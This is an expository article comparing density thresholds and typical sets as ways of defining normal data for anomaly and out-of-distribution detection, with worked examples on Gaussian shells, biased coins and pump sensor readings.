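# High-Density Regions and Typical Sets as Definitions of Normal Data

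## Density, volume and probability mass in high dimensions

High-density regions and typical sets are two definitions of normal data in statistics and machine learning. Both are used to decide which new inputs should count as normal, given only normal examples. This problem arises wherever abnormal cases are rare or too varied to list in advance. An engineer maintaining a fleet of pumps may have years of vibration readings from healthy machines and only three or four from machines about to fail. Waiting for enough failures to train a classifier could take decades, and the next failure might look like none of the earlier ones. So the engineer has to describe healthy readings well enough to detect anything that differs from them.

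The usual way to decide whether a new input is normal is to fit a probability distribution to normal examples and see where the input falls in it. This works well when each input has one or two measurements. With hundreds or thousands, the regions where the density is highest can be far from the regions where samples land, and it is not obvious which should count as normal.

### The basic terms

Density is probability per unit of volume at a point. Probability mass is the total probability of a region, which is density added up over the region's volume. Similarly, a country's population is its population density added up over its area. Monaco has roughly 19,000 people per square kilometre and Canada about four, yet Canada has about a thousand times as many people because its area is so much larger. The mode is the point of highest density. For adult heights, it is near the middle of the range.

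"Volume" here means volume in a space with one axis per measurement, so a reading of 100 numbers is a point in 100-dimensional space. A 32×32-pixel colour image, with three brightness values per pixel, is a point in 3,072-dimensional space.

The log-likelihood of an input is the logarithm of the density or probability that a model assigns to it, measured in nats for natural logarithms and bits for base 2. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, heads has a log-likelihood of log 0.8, or −0.22 nats, and tails has log 0.2, or −1.61 nats. A distribution's entropy is the average negative log-likelihood of its own samples, which for this coin is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50 nats. The average negative log-likelihood per toss approaches 0.50 nats over many tosses, although no single toss has that value.

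An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data. For example, a photograph of a house number is out-of-distribution for a system trained on animals and vehicles. A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs it rejects, and its power is the share of out-of-distribution inputs it rejects. A pump monitor that flags 50 of 1,000 healthy readings and 160 of 200 faulty ones has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%.

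Both figures change when the engineer moves the threshold, so researchers often also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input scores as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one. If the faulty reading scores as more abnormal in 90% of such pairs, the AUROC is 0.9. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means foreign inputs tend to score as more normal than normal ones.

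### The Gaussian shell

The standard Gaussian distribution is the easiest place to watch density and mass separate, because almost everything about it has a formula. A sample in d dimensions is a list of d independent numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density at a point x is

log p(x) = −½‖x‖² − (d/2) log 2π

where ‖x‖ is the distance from x to the centre. The second term is the same everywhere, so only the squared distance matters, and the mode is the centre.

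A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of its d squared coordinates. Each square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). The sum follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, as Bob Carpenter notes in a 2017 case study for Stan, a programming language for statistical modelling. For d = 100 the squared distance is therefore 100, give or take 14, and for d = 3,072 it is 3,072, give or take 78. The spread shrinks relative to the mean as d grows. In 3,072 dimensions, the chance that the squared distance differs from d by more than 20% is less than one in two million, according to a tail bound in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026).

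Samples lie near radius √d. A change of √(2d) in the squared radius therefore changes the radius by about √(2d) / (2√d) = 1/√2, or 0.71. This value does not depend on d, so the samples occupy a shell whose thickness stays roughly constant as its radius grows.

Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, drew 100 random points in each of several dimensions and found that their distances from the centre clustered near √d. The average distance was 10.10 for d = 100, 100.03 for d = 10,000 and 1,000.03 for d = 1,000,000, with variances of 0.54, 0.52 and 0.44. Wegner also proves that the expected distance is always within 1/√d of √d and that the variance never exceeds 2. By the Gaussian Annulus Theorem, the probability that a sample's distance from the centre differs from √d by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−ε²/16), for any ε up to √d. For ε = 10, this probability is at most 0.4%,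 even in a million dimensions, where the radius is 1,000. The constant 16 makes the bound loose, and the actual shell is much thinner.

Although the density peaks at the centre, little of the probability mass lies there because the region near the centre has so little volume. The volume of a ball of radius r grows as rᵈ, so a thin shell at radius r has a volume proportional to rᵈ⁻¹. Multiplying by the density gives the shell's probability mass, which is proportional to rᵈ⁻¹ exp(−r²/2). As r increases, the first factor rises steeply, while the second falls slowly at first and then very fast.

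For a standard Gaussian with d = 100, the density falls by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁶ between radius 5 and radius 10. The volume of a thin shell of fixed thickness grows by a factor of 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, so the shell at radius 10 contains about 3 × 10¹³ times as much probability as the one at radius 5. Between radius 10 and radius 20, the volume again grows by a factor of 2⁹⁹, but the density falls by a factor of more than 10⁶⁵, so the probability in the shell falls by a factor of more than 10³⁵. The two effects balance at r = √(d−1), or about 9.95 for d = 100, where the shell contains the most probability.

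The density is much higher at the centre than in the shell. A usual sample has a squared distance of about d from the centre, so its log-density is about d/2 nats below that of the mode. In 100 dimensions the gap is 50 nats, which makes the centre e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times denser. Yet samples almost never fall near the centre. *Linear Regression with an Unknown Permutation* (2016) gives a bound on the lower tail of the chi-square distribution, by which the squared distance is p or less with probability at most ((p/d) exp(1 − p/d))^(d/2). In 100 dimensions, a sample within half the usual radius has a squared distance of 25 or less, and the probability of this is at most 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

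For a 32×32 colour image, the shell has a radius of about 55.4, and the gap in log-density between the mode and the average sample is about 1,536 nats, a factor of roughly 10⁶⁶⁷ in density. The log-densities of the samples vary little, with a standard deviation of √(d/2), or about 39 nats. The mode's log-density is therefore about 39 standard deviations above the average sample's, compared with about 7 in 100 dimensions.

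None of this is visible in the one- and two-dimensional pictures from which most people learn what a Gaussian looks like. Carpenter drew 10,000 samples in each of 15 dimensions between 1 and 256 and compared their log-densities with the value at the centre. Five of those dimensions show the trend:

| Dimensions | Median distance from centre | Median log-density of samples | Log-density that 1 sample in 200 exceeds | Log-density at the centre |
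|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −3 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| 16 | 3.9 | −22 | −17.4 | −14.7 |
| 64 | 8.0 | −90 | −78.1 | −58.8 |
| 256 | 16.0 | −363 | −335.7 | −235.2 |

In one or two dimensions, the highest-density samples have almost the same log-density as the mode. By 16 dimensions their log-densities differ noticeably, and by 256 dimensions the difference is 100 nats.

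The gap in log-density between a Gaussian's mode and its typical samples depends on the shape of the distribution as well as the number of dimensions. Correlations between coordinates don't change it, since stretching or rotating a Gaussian changes the log-density of every point by the same amount. But a uniform distribution over a cube has no such gap in any number of dimensions, because its density is the same at every point in the cube. How far the Gaussian calculation applies to real data depends on how unevenly the data's density varies.

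### A Gaussian around a grey image

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) illustrate the calculation with an image in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They centre a high-dimensional Gaussian on the all-grey image, in which every pixel has the value 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This image has the highest density, but samples drawn from the Gaussian never resemble it.

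This is because each sample is the grey image plus an independent random disturbance to every value, so it looks like static on an untuned television. Suppose the image has 3,072 values and the disturbances have a standard deviation of 30 brightness levels. Each value has a 38% chance of landing within 15 levels of 128, but the chance that all 3,072 do so is less than 1 in 10¹²⁸⁰. Carpenter similarly points out that a member of a population who is average in every respect would be an outlier, because hardly anyone is close to average in so many ways at once.

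Two intuitions about the grey image conflict, though both rest on correct arithmetic. Any particular image of static is far less probable than the grey one, by that factor of 10⁶⁶⁷ for a usual sample, so it seems strange to call the grey image abnormal and accept the static. On the other hand, the static images together have practically all the probability, and someone who found a plain grey image in a batch of supposed samples would suspect a broken camera before luck.

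### Two rules for what counts as normal

The density rule accepts an input if its log-density is above a threshold. The typicality rule accepts an input if its log-density is close to the average log-density of real samples, so it also rejects inputs whose log-density is too high.

The density rule is the older rule in anomaly detection. Nalisnick and colleagues trace it through several papers from the mid-1990s, including one by Tarassenko and colleagues on finding masses in mammograms, and they know of no earlier work in that line of research that treats an unusually high density as a warning sign. The rule is arguably optimal, since it accepts the smallest possible volume for a given share of the probability. The typicality rule comes from information theory, where the set it accepts is called the typical set.

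Suppose the density rule and the typicality rule may each reject 5% of normal samples from a 100-dimensional Gaussian, and the typicality rule divides its 5% equally between scores that are too low and scores that are too high. The density rule then accepts a solid ball of radius 11.15, while the typicality rule accepts a hollow shell between radius 8.62 and radius 11.38. The rules therefore disagree about the interior within radius 8.62, which only the density rule accepts, and the thin band between 11.15 and 11.38, which only the typicality rule accepts. The typicality rule has a larger outer limit because it uses half of its 5% to reject samples in the interior.

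A density rule with an extra clause that rejects the deep interior, meaning everything within radius 5, would raise fewer than one additional false alarm in 10¹³ normal samples. Normal samples alone cannot show whether the clause is worth having, because they almost never land there. The clause is useful only if some foreign inputs score far higher than normal data, since a detector without it would pass all of those inputs.

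Trained deep generative models sometimes assign high likelihoods to inputs unlike their training data. These models are neural networks that learn to produce samples like their training data, and the ones discussed here also assign each input a likelihood. Glow, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 dataset, gives higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images themselves, though its own samples never look like house numbers. Another model was trained on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Of all the inputs researchers tried on it, an all-black image had the highest density, yet nobody has seen the model generate one.

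Nalisnick and colleagues conjecture that these inputs, like the grey image, lie in a region with high density but almost no probability mass. The resemblance is suggestive, but weaker evidence than the Gaussian calculation, where the density is known exactly. A neural network's density is an estimate, and a bad estimate could also assign higher density to house numbers than to frogs.

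## The case for density thresholds

People who threshold density want a detector to accept nearly all normal data and as little else as possible. The more volume the detector accepts, the more abnormal inputs could pass unnoticed, so they look for the smallest-volume set that holds, say, 95% of the probability.

### The smallest set with a given probability

Let p(x) be the density of normal data and α the false-alarm rate. The highest-density region is

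R = {x : p(x) ≥ c}

with the threshold c chosen so that R has probability 1 − α. Accepting R is the density rule, also called a one-sided likelihood test. Minini and Wasem (2025), in *A sampling method based on highest density regions*, give two criteria from the statistician Rob Hyndman for such a region. It has the smallest possible volume, and every point in it is at least as dense as any point outside.

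The first criterion follows from the second, and the proof takes a few lines. Let S be any other set with at least as much probability as R. Set aside the part that R and S share. Call what remains of R the set A, and what remains of S the set B. Since S has at least as much probability as R, B has at least as much as A. Every point in A has a density of c or more, so A's volume is at most P(A)/c. Every point in B has a density below c, so B's volume is at least P(B)/c. Therefore

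vol(A) ≤ P(A)/c ≤ P(B)/c ≤ vol(B)

and putting the shared part back shows that R has no more volume than S.

The proof does not depend on the number of dimensions or the shape of the distribution, and the region can consist of several pieces. Suppose a pump runs at two speeds, so that one of its readings clusters around −4 and +4 with a standard deviation of 1 in each cluster. The 95% highest-density region is a pair of intervals with a total length of about 7.8, excluding the gap between them. An interval that leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end runs from −5.6 to 5.6, a length of 11.3, and includes 0, a reading the healthy pump almost never produces.

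Ties in density cause a minor complication. In a uniform distribution over a cube, every set with 95% of the probability has 95% of the volume, so there is no single smallest set. When many points share one density, the region's probability can also jump as the threshold passes that value, so there may be no threshold that gives exactly the requested coverage (O'Neill, 2022). The region is still a smallest set for the coverage it has.

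Statisticians used such sets for several purposes before anyone applied them to neural networks. O'Neill credits the highest-density region to Box and Tiao in 1973 and to Hyndman, who wrote the 1996 article "Computing and Graphing Highest Density Regions". A parallel line of work started by minimizing the set's volume, from which a density threshold follows. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) names Einmahl and Mason (1992) and Polonik (1997) as the founding contributions to that work, and treats anything outside a minimum-volume set with high coverage as abnormal.

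Polonik (1997) fixes a family of candidate shapes in *Minimum volume sets and generalized quantile processes*, such as intervals, ellipsoids or convex sets, and looks for the smallest one that contains a given share of the sample. If the family includes the true density level sets, this search estimates the highest-density region without estimating the density first. Scott and Nowak add in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* that this approach is practical because an engineer can more easily say what share of normal data to accept than what density to require.

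Estimating a high-density region gets hard quickly, though. Polonik measures error as the probability of the region where the estimated and true sets disagree. For ellipsoids, the error falls almost as fast as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of samples, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. For convex sets in d dimensions, where d is greater than three, Polonik's guaranteed rate is only n^(−1/(d+1)). In 100 dimensions, halving that bound would take 2¹⁰¹, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰, times as much data. The argument for density thresholds therefore supports the high-density region as the right one to estimate, but whether a detector can estimate it accurately depends on how much its designer already knows about the shape of normal data.

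### Foreign inputs that could be anywhere

The accepted region is kept small in order to reject more foreign inputs, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in the theory of hypothesis tests, gives a condition under which this works. Let q(x) be the density of foreign inputs. Among all rules with the same false-alarm rate, the most powerful one rejects the points where the ratio q(x)/p(x) is largest. If foreign inputs spread evenly over the whole space, q is a constant k, and the ratio k/p(x) is largest where p(x) is smallest, so the most powerful rule is the density rule.

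The volume proof gives the same result. If foreign inputs are spread evenly over the space, the share that a detector misses is the volume it accepts divided by the volume of the space, so the detector that accepts the least volume misses the fewest foreign inputs.

This result holds even if the engineer doesn't know how common anomalies are. *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (2009) treats each test input as a draw from a mixture of normal data and evenly spread anomalies, and the minimum-volume set gives the most powerful test whatever the proportion of anomalies. The engineer also doesn't need to choose a false-alarm rate first. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) point out in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that density ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio when anomalies are evenly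 spread, so it also achieves the best possible AUROC in that case.

Bishop applied this reasoning to neural networks in 1994, in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. A network trained to monitor oil flow through multiphase pipelines, which carry oil, gas and water together, might give unreliable outputs when its inputs differed from the training data, and operators could not tell when this was happening. Bishop proposed measuring each input's novelty and studied how it related to the reliability of the network's output.

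As Järve and colleagues restate the argument, Bishop assumes that novel inputs are uniform over some region of the input space and applies Bayes' rule. If a fraction π of inputs are novel, an input is more likely to be novel than normal when πk > (1 − π)p(x), or equivalently when

p(x) < πk/(1 − π)

The threshold here comes from the expected frequency of novel inputs instead of a chosen false-alarm rate, but it is still a threshold on density alone.

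Proponents assume that anomalies are spread evenly because they don't know where anomalies will fall. An engineer who doesn't know how the next pump will fail has no grounds for expecting its readings in one place more than another. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the uniform distribution as a default uninformative prior on anomalies. It also finds the same assumption in well-known methods that never state it, including kernel density estimation and the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data. A uniform distribution requires a bounded space, but sensor readings and pixel values have limited ranges anyway.

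The density rule is optimal even when anomalies aren't spread evenly, as long as the ratio of anomaly density to normal density, q(x)/p(x), depends only on p(x) and falls as p(x) rises. Suppose healthy readings follow a standard Gaussian and faulty ones follow a Gaussian with the same centre but a larger standard deviation s. The logarithm of the ratio is a constant plus ½‖x‖²(1 − 1/s²), which grows with distance from the centre, so the most powerful rule rejects the least dense points. Many faults plausibly fit this pattern, since readings from worn machines tend to vary more than those from sound ones.

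### The price of accepting the centre

The 100-dimensional Gaussian puts numbers on the argument. Minini and Wasem give a formula for the density threshold, which for a standard Gaussian is

c = (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−χ²/2)

where χ² is the value that the squared distance of a sample stays below with probability 1 − α. For d = 100 and 95% coverage, this value is 124.3, which gives the solid ball of radius 11.15 from the earlier comparison of the two rules, with a log-density threshold of −154.1 nats.

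The typicality rule's equal-tailed shell has the same coverage but a very different volume. Volume in 100 dimensions is proportional to the squared radius raised to the 50th power, so small differences at the outer edge become large differences in volume:

| Accepted region | Squared distance from centre | Normal samples accepted | Volume relative to the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-density ball | 0 to 124.3 | 95% | 1 |
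| Equal-tailed shell | 74.2 to 129.6 | 95% | 7.8 |
| Shell that rejects only 0.1% on the inside | 61.9 to 124.5 | 95% | 1.07 |

The equal-tailed shell has nearly eight times the volume of the solid ball, even though it is hollow. Its outer radius is only 2% larger than the ball's, but this multiplies the enclosed volume by (129.6/124.3)⁵⁰, or about 7.8. Its hollow interior has only (74.2/124.3)⁵⁰ of the ball's volume, or about 6 × 10⁻¹².

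Compared with the ball, the shell excludes the interior and adds a thin band at the outside. The interior and the band each hold 2.5% of the probability, but the band has about a trillion times the volume. If foreign inputs were spread evenly through the ball, only about one in 160 billion would fall in the interior. Accepting the interior, which contains the mode, therefore adds almost no volume. Excluding it greatly enlarges the accepted region if the detector has to make up the lost probability at the edge.

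However, most of the shell's extra volume comes from placing half of the false alarms in the interior. In the last row of the table, a shell with only a fiftieth of them there is 7% larger than the ball and still excludes the centre. The comparison is therefore a strong argument against an equal split but only a slight one against excluding the most probable points.

How much the extra volume matters depends on how close the foreign inputs are to the normal data. If they spread evenly over a cube that extends from −12 to 12 on every axis, both the ball and the equal-tailed shell miss fewer than one in 10⁷¹, too few for anyone to observe the difference. If they are faulty readings that vary 20% more than healthy ones, the ball detects about 83% of them and the shell about 75%, which is a useful gain but far smaller than a factor of eight might suggest.

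Nalisnick and colleagues, who argue for the typicality rule, concede in a footnote that the typical set is not the smallest set of high probability. They add that the two sets have sizes of the same order, which is a result about long sequences.

There is also a reason to call the centre normal that doesn't depend on volume. In 100 dimensions, an average sample is about 10 units from the centre but about 14 units from another sample, so the centre is closer to most of the data than the data points are to one another. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training example, which Järve and colleagues regard as a stand-in for density estimation, would readily classify the centre as normal. In the pump room, the centre is a pump with all 100 readings exactly at their healthy averages, and shutting it down for that seems unreasonable.

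### Foreign inputs that gather at the centre

However, an ordinary fault can produce such a reading. Suppose half of the pump's sensors have failed and the logging software replaces each missing value with that sensor's average. The squared distance from the centre then comes from only the 50 working sensors, so it is about 50, give or take 10. The density rule accepts nearly all of these records because their density is far above the threshold, while the equal-tailed shell rejects more than 98% of them.

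The first objection to density thresholds is that foreign inputs can fall in the dense interior, even though it occupies little volume. A process that removes variation will push them there. If faulty readings follow a Gaussian with the same mean as healthy ones but a smaller standard deviation, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is largest at the centre. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful rule then rejects the densest points first, whereas a density threshold rejects them last. The image models that assign higher density to house numbers than to their own training data may be an example.

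Defenders of density thresholds reply that the objection relies on an assumption about foreign inputs. They argue that an engineer who expects failed sensors should test for them directly rather than use the typicality rule, which is a blunter test. A check for values exactly equal to the sensor's average would catch every record with filled-in values. The shell does much worse on smaller failures, rejecting only about 12% of records in which 10 of the 100 values are filled in.

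*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticizes both rules but lends this reply some support. It finds that typicality has pathologies very similar to those of density and also depends on a subjective choice of which features separate foreign inputs from normal ones. In its one-dimensional example, even a perfect model of normal data makes a poor detector. Normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0, and all the foreign inputs come from the right. The Gaussian model that detects them best has a mean of minus infinity, because it ranks inputs purely by how far to the right they lie.

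The reply is correct, but it also applies to the even spread. Scott and Blanchard (2009) observe in *Novelty detection* that most work implicitly assumes uniform novelties. They consider situations where this assumption is optimal extremely unlikely, and warn that the density rule can perform arbitrarily poorly when novelties are far from uniform and overlap with normal data. For example, an image drawn evenly from the space of all images is random static, but a detector's users mostly worry about other things, such as a photograph of the wrong kind of object.

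Whether foreign inputs are spread evenly also depends on the units. Take a vibration amplitude whose logarithm follows a standard Gaussian. Measured in millimetres per second, the density is about 0.66 at an amplitude of 0.4 and 0.40 at an amplitude of 1, so 0.4 looks more normal. On a logarithmic scale the densities are 0.26 and 0.40, and the order reverses. Järve and colleagues give a similar example, and Scott and Nowak's definition makes the choice explicit by requiring a reference measure, which specifies what counts as volume. An engineer who picks decibels over millimetres per second therefore also changes which distribution of foreign inputs counts as even. Järve and colleagues suspect that some transformation of the space always makes foreign inputs uniform, but they leave this for future work, and finding the transformation would presumably require knowing where the foreign inputs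 are.

Sometimes the engineer can find out. Scott and Blanchard assume that, besides the examples known to be normal, there is an unlabelled sample in which a fraction π of the inputs is foreign. The density of that sample divided by the density of normal data is

(1 − π) + π q(x)/p(x)

which rises and falls with q(x)/p(x). A classifier trained to tell the unlabelled sample from the normal one therefore learns to rank inputs in the optimal order, wherever the foreign inputs lie and without anyone having to know π.

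In the pump example, suppose 200 of 10,000 unlabelled records have half their values filled in. A healthy fleet would have about 250 records, give or take 16, inside a squared radius of 74.2, while this one would have about 440. The density rule would classify each of those records as normal individually, but the engineer can see the excess by counting them. The method requires a reasonable number of foreign inputs in the unlabelled sample, so it cannot help with the first failure of its kind.

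## The case for typical sets

The argument for density thresholds relies on an assumption about where foreign inputs fall. Proponents of typical sets start from the normal data instead. They look for properties that nearly all real samples share and count an input as normal if it has them too. One such property is a log-likelihood close to the average. A short proof shows that nearly all long sequences of independent draws have this property.

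### The asymptotic equipartition property

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) introduced the idea of a typical set. Shannon considered a long message of n independently drawn symbols, in which symbol i has probability pᵢ. The message will probably contain symbol i about npᵢ times, so its probability is roughly p₁ raised to the power np₁, times p₂ raised to the power np₂, and so on. The base-2 logarithm of that product is −nH, where H is the entropy of one symbol in bits, so nearly all long messages drawn this way have a probability of roughly 2^(−nH).

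In the textbook *Elements of Information Theory* (2006), Cover and Thomas derive this from the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent draws approaches its expected value. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, so its negative log-likelihood per symbol is an average:

−(1/n) log p(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/n) [−log p(x₁) − … − log p(xₙ)]

Each term in the brackets has expected value H, by the definition of entropy, so the average approaches H as n grows. This is the asymptotic equipartition property, which Cover and Thomas summarize as "Almost all events are almost equally surprising."

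The typical set for a margin ε contains every sequence that satisfies

H − ε ≤ −(1/n) log p(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ H + ε

Each member of the typical set has a probability between 2^(−n(H+ε)) and 2^(−n(H−ε)). For large enough n, the set's total probability is above 1 − ε.

These bounds also limit the size of the typical set. Each member has probability at least 2^(−n(H+ε)), and the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the set has at most 2^(n(H+ε)) members. For large n, the probabilities add up to more than 1 − ε, and each is at most 2^(−n(H−ε)), so the set has at least (1 − ε) 2^(n(H−ε)) members.

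The Gaussian shell is also a typical set, with density in place of probability and volume in place of a count. A sample from a d-dimensional standard Gaussian is a sequence of d independent draws. Its negative log-density differs from the entropy by ½(‖x‖² − d) nats, so the typical set consists of the points whose squared distance from the centre is close to d.

### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

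A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits per toss, or 46.9 bits for 100 tosses. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a probability of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, because changing one head to a tail makes a sequence nine times less probable. Any particular sequence with 90 heads is about 3.5 billion times less probable than all heads, but there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ such sequences, and their total probability is 13%.

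| Tails in 100 tosses | Probability of each sequence | Number of sequences | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁷ | 3.4% |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 13.2% |
| 15 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 3.3% |
| 20 | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.1% |

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 sequences. MacKay (2003), in *The Source Coding Theorem*, prints 15 random sequences from a source with these probabilities. Their log-likelihoods range from −65.9 to −37.3 bits, while the most probable sequence has a log-likelihood of −15.2 bits.

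With a margin of 0.2 bits per toss, the typical set consists of the sequences with 4 to 16 tails, which together have 97.2% of the probability. All 15 of MacKay's samples fall in this range. But a sequence with 4 tails is about 280 billion times as probable as one with 16, and MacKay warns that the members are similar only in the logarithms of their probabilities. For this coin, the standard deviation of the log-likelihood is about 0.95√n bits, so it grows with the number of tosses but shrinks as a share of the total.

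The all-heads sequence has a negative log-likelihood of 0.152 bits per toss, whatever its length. This is 0.317 bits below the entropy, so a typical set with any smaller margin excludes it, while a margin of 0.32 would include it. The law of large numbers allows the margin to be as small as one likes for long enough sequences, but for 100 tosses somebody has to choose it.

### How the typical set compares with the smallest set

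The smallest set with a given probability consists of the most probable sequences, added in descending order until their total reaches that probability. It is the discrete counterpart of the highest-density region, and it always includes the all-heads sequence. At 97.2%, it contains every sequence with up to 15 tails and about 59% of those with 16.

That comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁸ sequences, compared with 1.65 × 10¹⁸ in the typical set. The typical set leaves out the 166,751 sequences with three or fewer tails, which have 0.8% of the probability, and instead includes about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ more sequences with 16 tails. The Gaussian shell is inefficient in the same way, because it leaves out the interior and instead includes a thin outer band. Still, each set contains only about one in a trillion of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences.

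For long sequences, both sets have about 2^(nH) members, to first order in the exponent. Shannon stated this result in the 1948 paper and proved it in an appendix. If M(q) is the number of sequences needed to reach a total probability q, counting from the most probable, then log₂ M(q)/n approaches H as n grows, for every q strictly between 0 and 1. For 100 tosses of the coin, this ratio is 0.43 bits per toss at q = 0.5 and 0.60 at q = 0.972, and both figures approach 0.469 as the sequences get longer.

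MacKay's proof shows why a much smaller set can't hold most of the probability when n is large. In a set of only 2^(n(H−2ε)) sequences, each one that is also in the typical set has probability at most 2^(−n(H−ε)), so together these contribute at most 2^(−nε). The rest lie outside the typical set, where the total probability is at most σ²/(ε²n), with σ² the variance of −log p for one symbol. Both bounds go to zero as n grows, so the smaller set's total probability does too. This holds even if the set includes all heads and every other unusually probable sequence, because there are too few of them to add much probability.

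Cover and Thomas define "to first order in the exponent" to mean that the logarithm of the ratio of the two sizes, divided by n, goes to zero. This is a loose standard, because the ratio itself can grow without limit. The equal-tailed Gaussian shell has 7.8 times the volume of the solid ball in 100 dimensions and about 190,000 times in 3,072 dimensions, yet the difference in log volume per dimension falls from 0.021 nats to 0.004. Nalisnick and colleagues rely on this theorem when they remark that the two sets are of the same order. The theorem doesn't refute the volume argument for density thresholds, because the share of evenly spread foreign inputs that a detector misses depends on the ratio itself.

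Information theorists can ignore the ratio because they use these sets mainly for compression. In *Information Theory*, Csiszár and Körner describe the minimum size of sets of large probability as the mathematical essence of the source coding theorem, which gives the limit on compression. The typical set is a convenient way to calculate that size.

A simple code from Cover and Thomas shows how little the most probable sequence matters for compression. The code gives each typical sequence a number, writes out the others in full, and adds one bit to mark which kind follows. For 100 tosses, a typical sequence takes 62 bits and any other takes 101. All heads therefore takes 39 bits more than it would inside the typical set, but it is so rare that this adds only 0.001 bits to the average length. The whole dispute over detectors is whether they should accept all heads, and compression gives no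 reason to decide either way.

### Sources with memory

The same result holds for dependent symbols if the source is stationary and ergodic. A source is stationary if its statistics don't change over time, and ergodic if a single long run is enough to reveal them. The entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty about the next symbol given all the earlier ones, replaces the entropy of one symbol. Cover and Thomas credit Shannon with stating this extension, and McMillan and Breiman with proving it for sources with finitely many symbols.

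Suppose a pump runs at either high or low speed, and each day it has a 10% chance of switching. Over a long period it spends half its days at each speed, so a day considered on its own has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin flip. But each day's speed is easy to predict from the previous day's, so the entropy rate is only 0.469 bits per day, the same as for the biased coin. There are therefore about 2⁴⁷ typical 100-day logs, instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The most probable logs are the two in which the pump never changes speed, and neither is typical.

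A narrow typical set can miss almost all samples from a source that is not ergodic. Suppose a machine picks either a fair coin or the 90% coin, with equal probability, and tosses it forever. This source is stationary but not ergodic. Its long sequences have negative log-likelihoods of either about 1 bit per toss or about 0.469, while the average over all sequences is about 0.73. A narrow typical set around 0.73 would contain almost no samples. A collection of photographs could behave similarly if half of them showed blank walls and half showed crowds.

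A single photograph is not a long sequence from a stationary source, so its log-likelihood is not guaranteed in general to be close to the average. An engineer has to check this for each model and dataset, for example by plotting the log-likelihoods of images held back from training. A batch of independently chosen photographs fits the theorem better because it is a sequence of independent draws.

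### Weak and strong typicality

So far, a typical sequence has meant one whose log-likelihood is close to its expected value, which information theorists call weak typicality. Yeung (2014), in *Weak Typicality*, calls a sequence's negative log-likelihood per symbol its empirical entropy, so a weakly typical sequence has an empirical entropy close to the true entropy. Strong typicality requires every symbol to appear with close to its expected frequency. For a finite set of symbols, strong typicality implies weak typicality, but the converse can fail.

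For the 90% coin, weak and strong typicality are equivalent because the log-likelihood depends only on the number of tails. For a fair coin they differ, because all sequences of 100 tosses have the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Weak typicality therefore accepts all of them, including 100 heads, while strong typicality rejects 100 heads because about half of the tosses should be tails.

The difference is clearer for a source in Shannon's paper that produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and has an entropy of 1.75 bits per letter. The negative log-likelihood is 1 bit for an A and 2 bits for a B, so a sequence of 25 As and 75 Bs averages exactly 1.75 bits per letter and is weakly typical for any margin. Yet it has half as many As as expected, three times as many Bs, and no Cs or Ds. The chance of drawing 100 letters without a single C or D is about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

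Shannon's first derivation started from symbol counts, so it described strongly typical messages. His formal theorem concerns only the probability of messages. When machine learning researchers test an input's log-likelihood, they use weak typicality, which is easier to satisfy than strong typicality.

### Matching the average statistics of real samples

The positive case for typical sets is that a normal example should look like the real ones. By the law of large numbers, any average over a long sequence is usually close to its expected value, whether it is the share of tails, the variance of the readings or the log-likelihood. An input whose average is far from that value, in either direction, therefore differs from nearly all real samples. If a hundred tosses gave 25 tails, most people would suspect that the coin had changed, and they should also be suspicious if there were none.

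How suspicious a run of 100 heads is depends on what else could have produced it. Suppose one coin in 1,000 has two heads and the rest land heads 90% of the time. A two-headed coin always gives 100 heads, while an ordinary one does so with probability 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. After 100 heads, the odds are about 38 to 1 that the coin has two heads. Ranking runs by density would make this run the most normal one possible.

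The example assumes that the foreign input has unusually little variation, but such inputs are common. For example, a stuck sensor removes variation from a pump's readings, and a covered lens removes it from a photograph.

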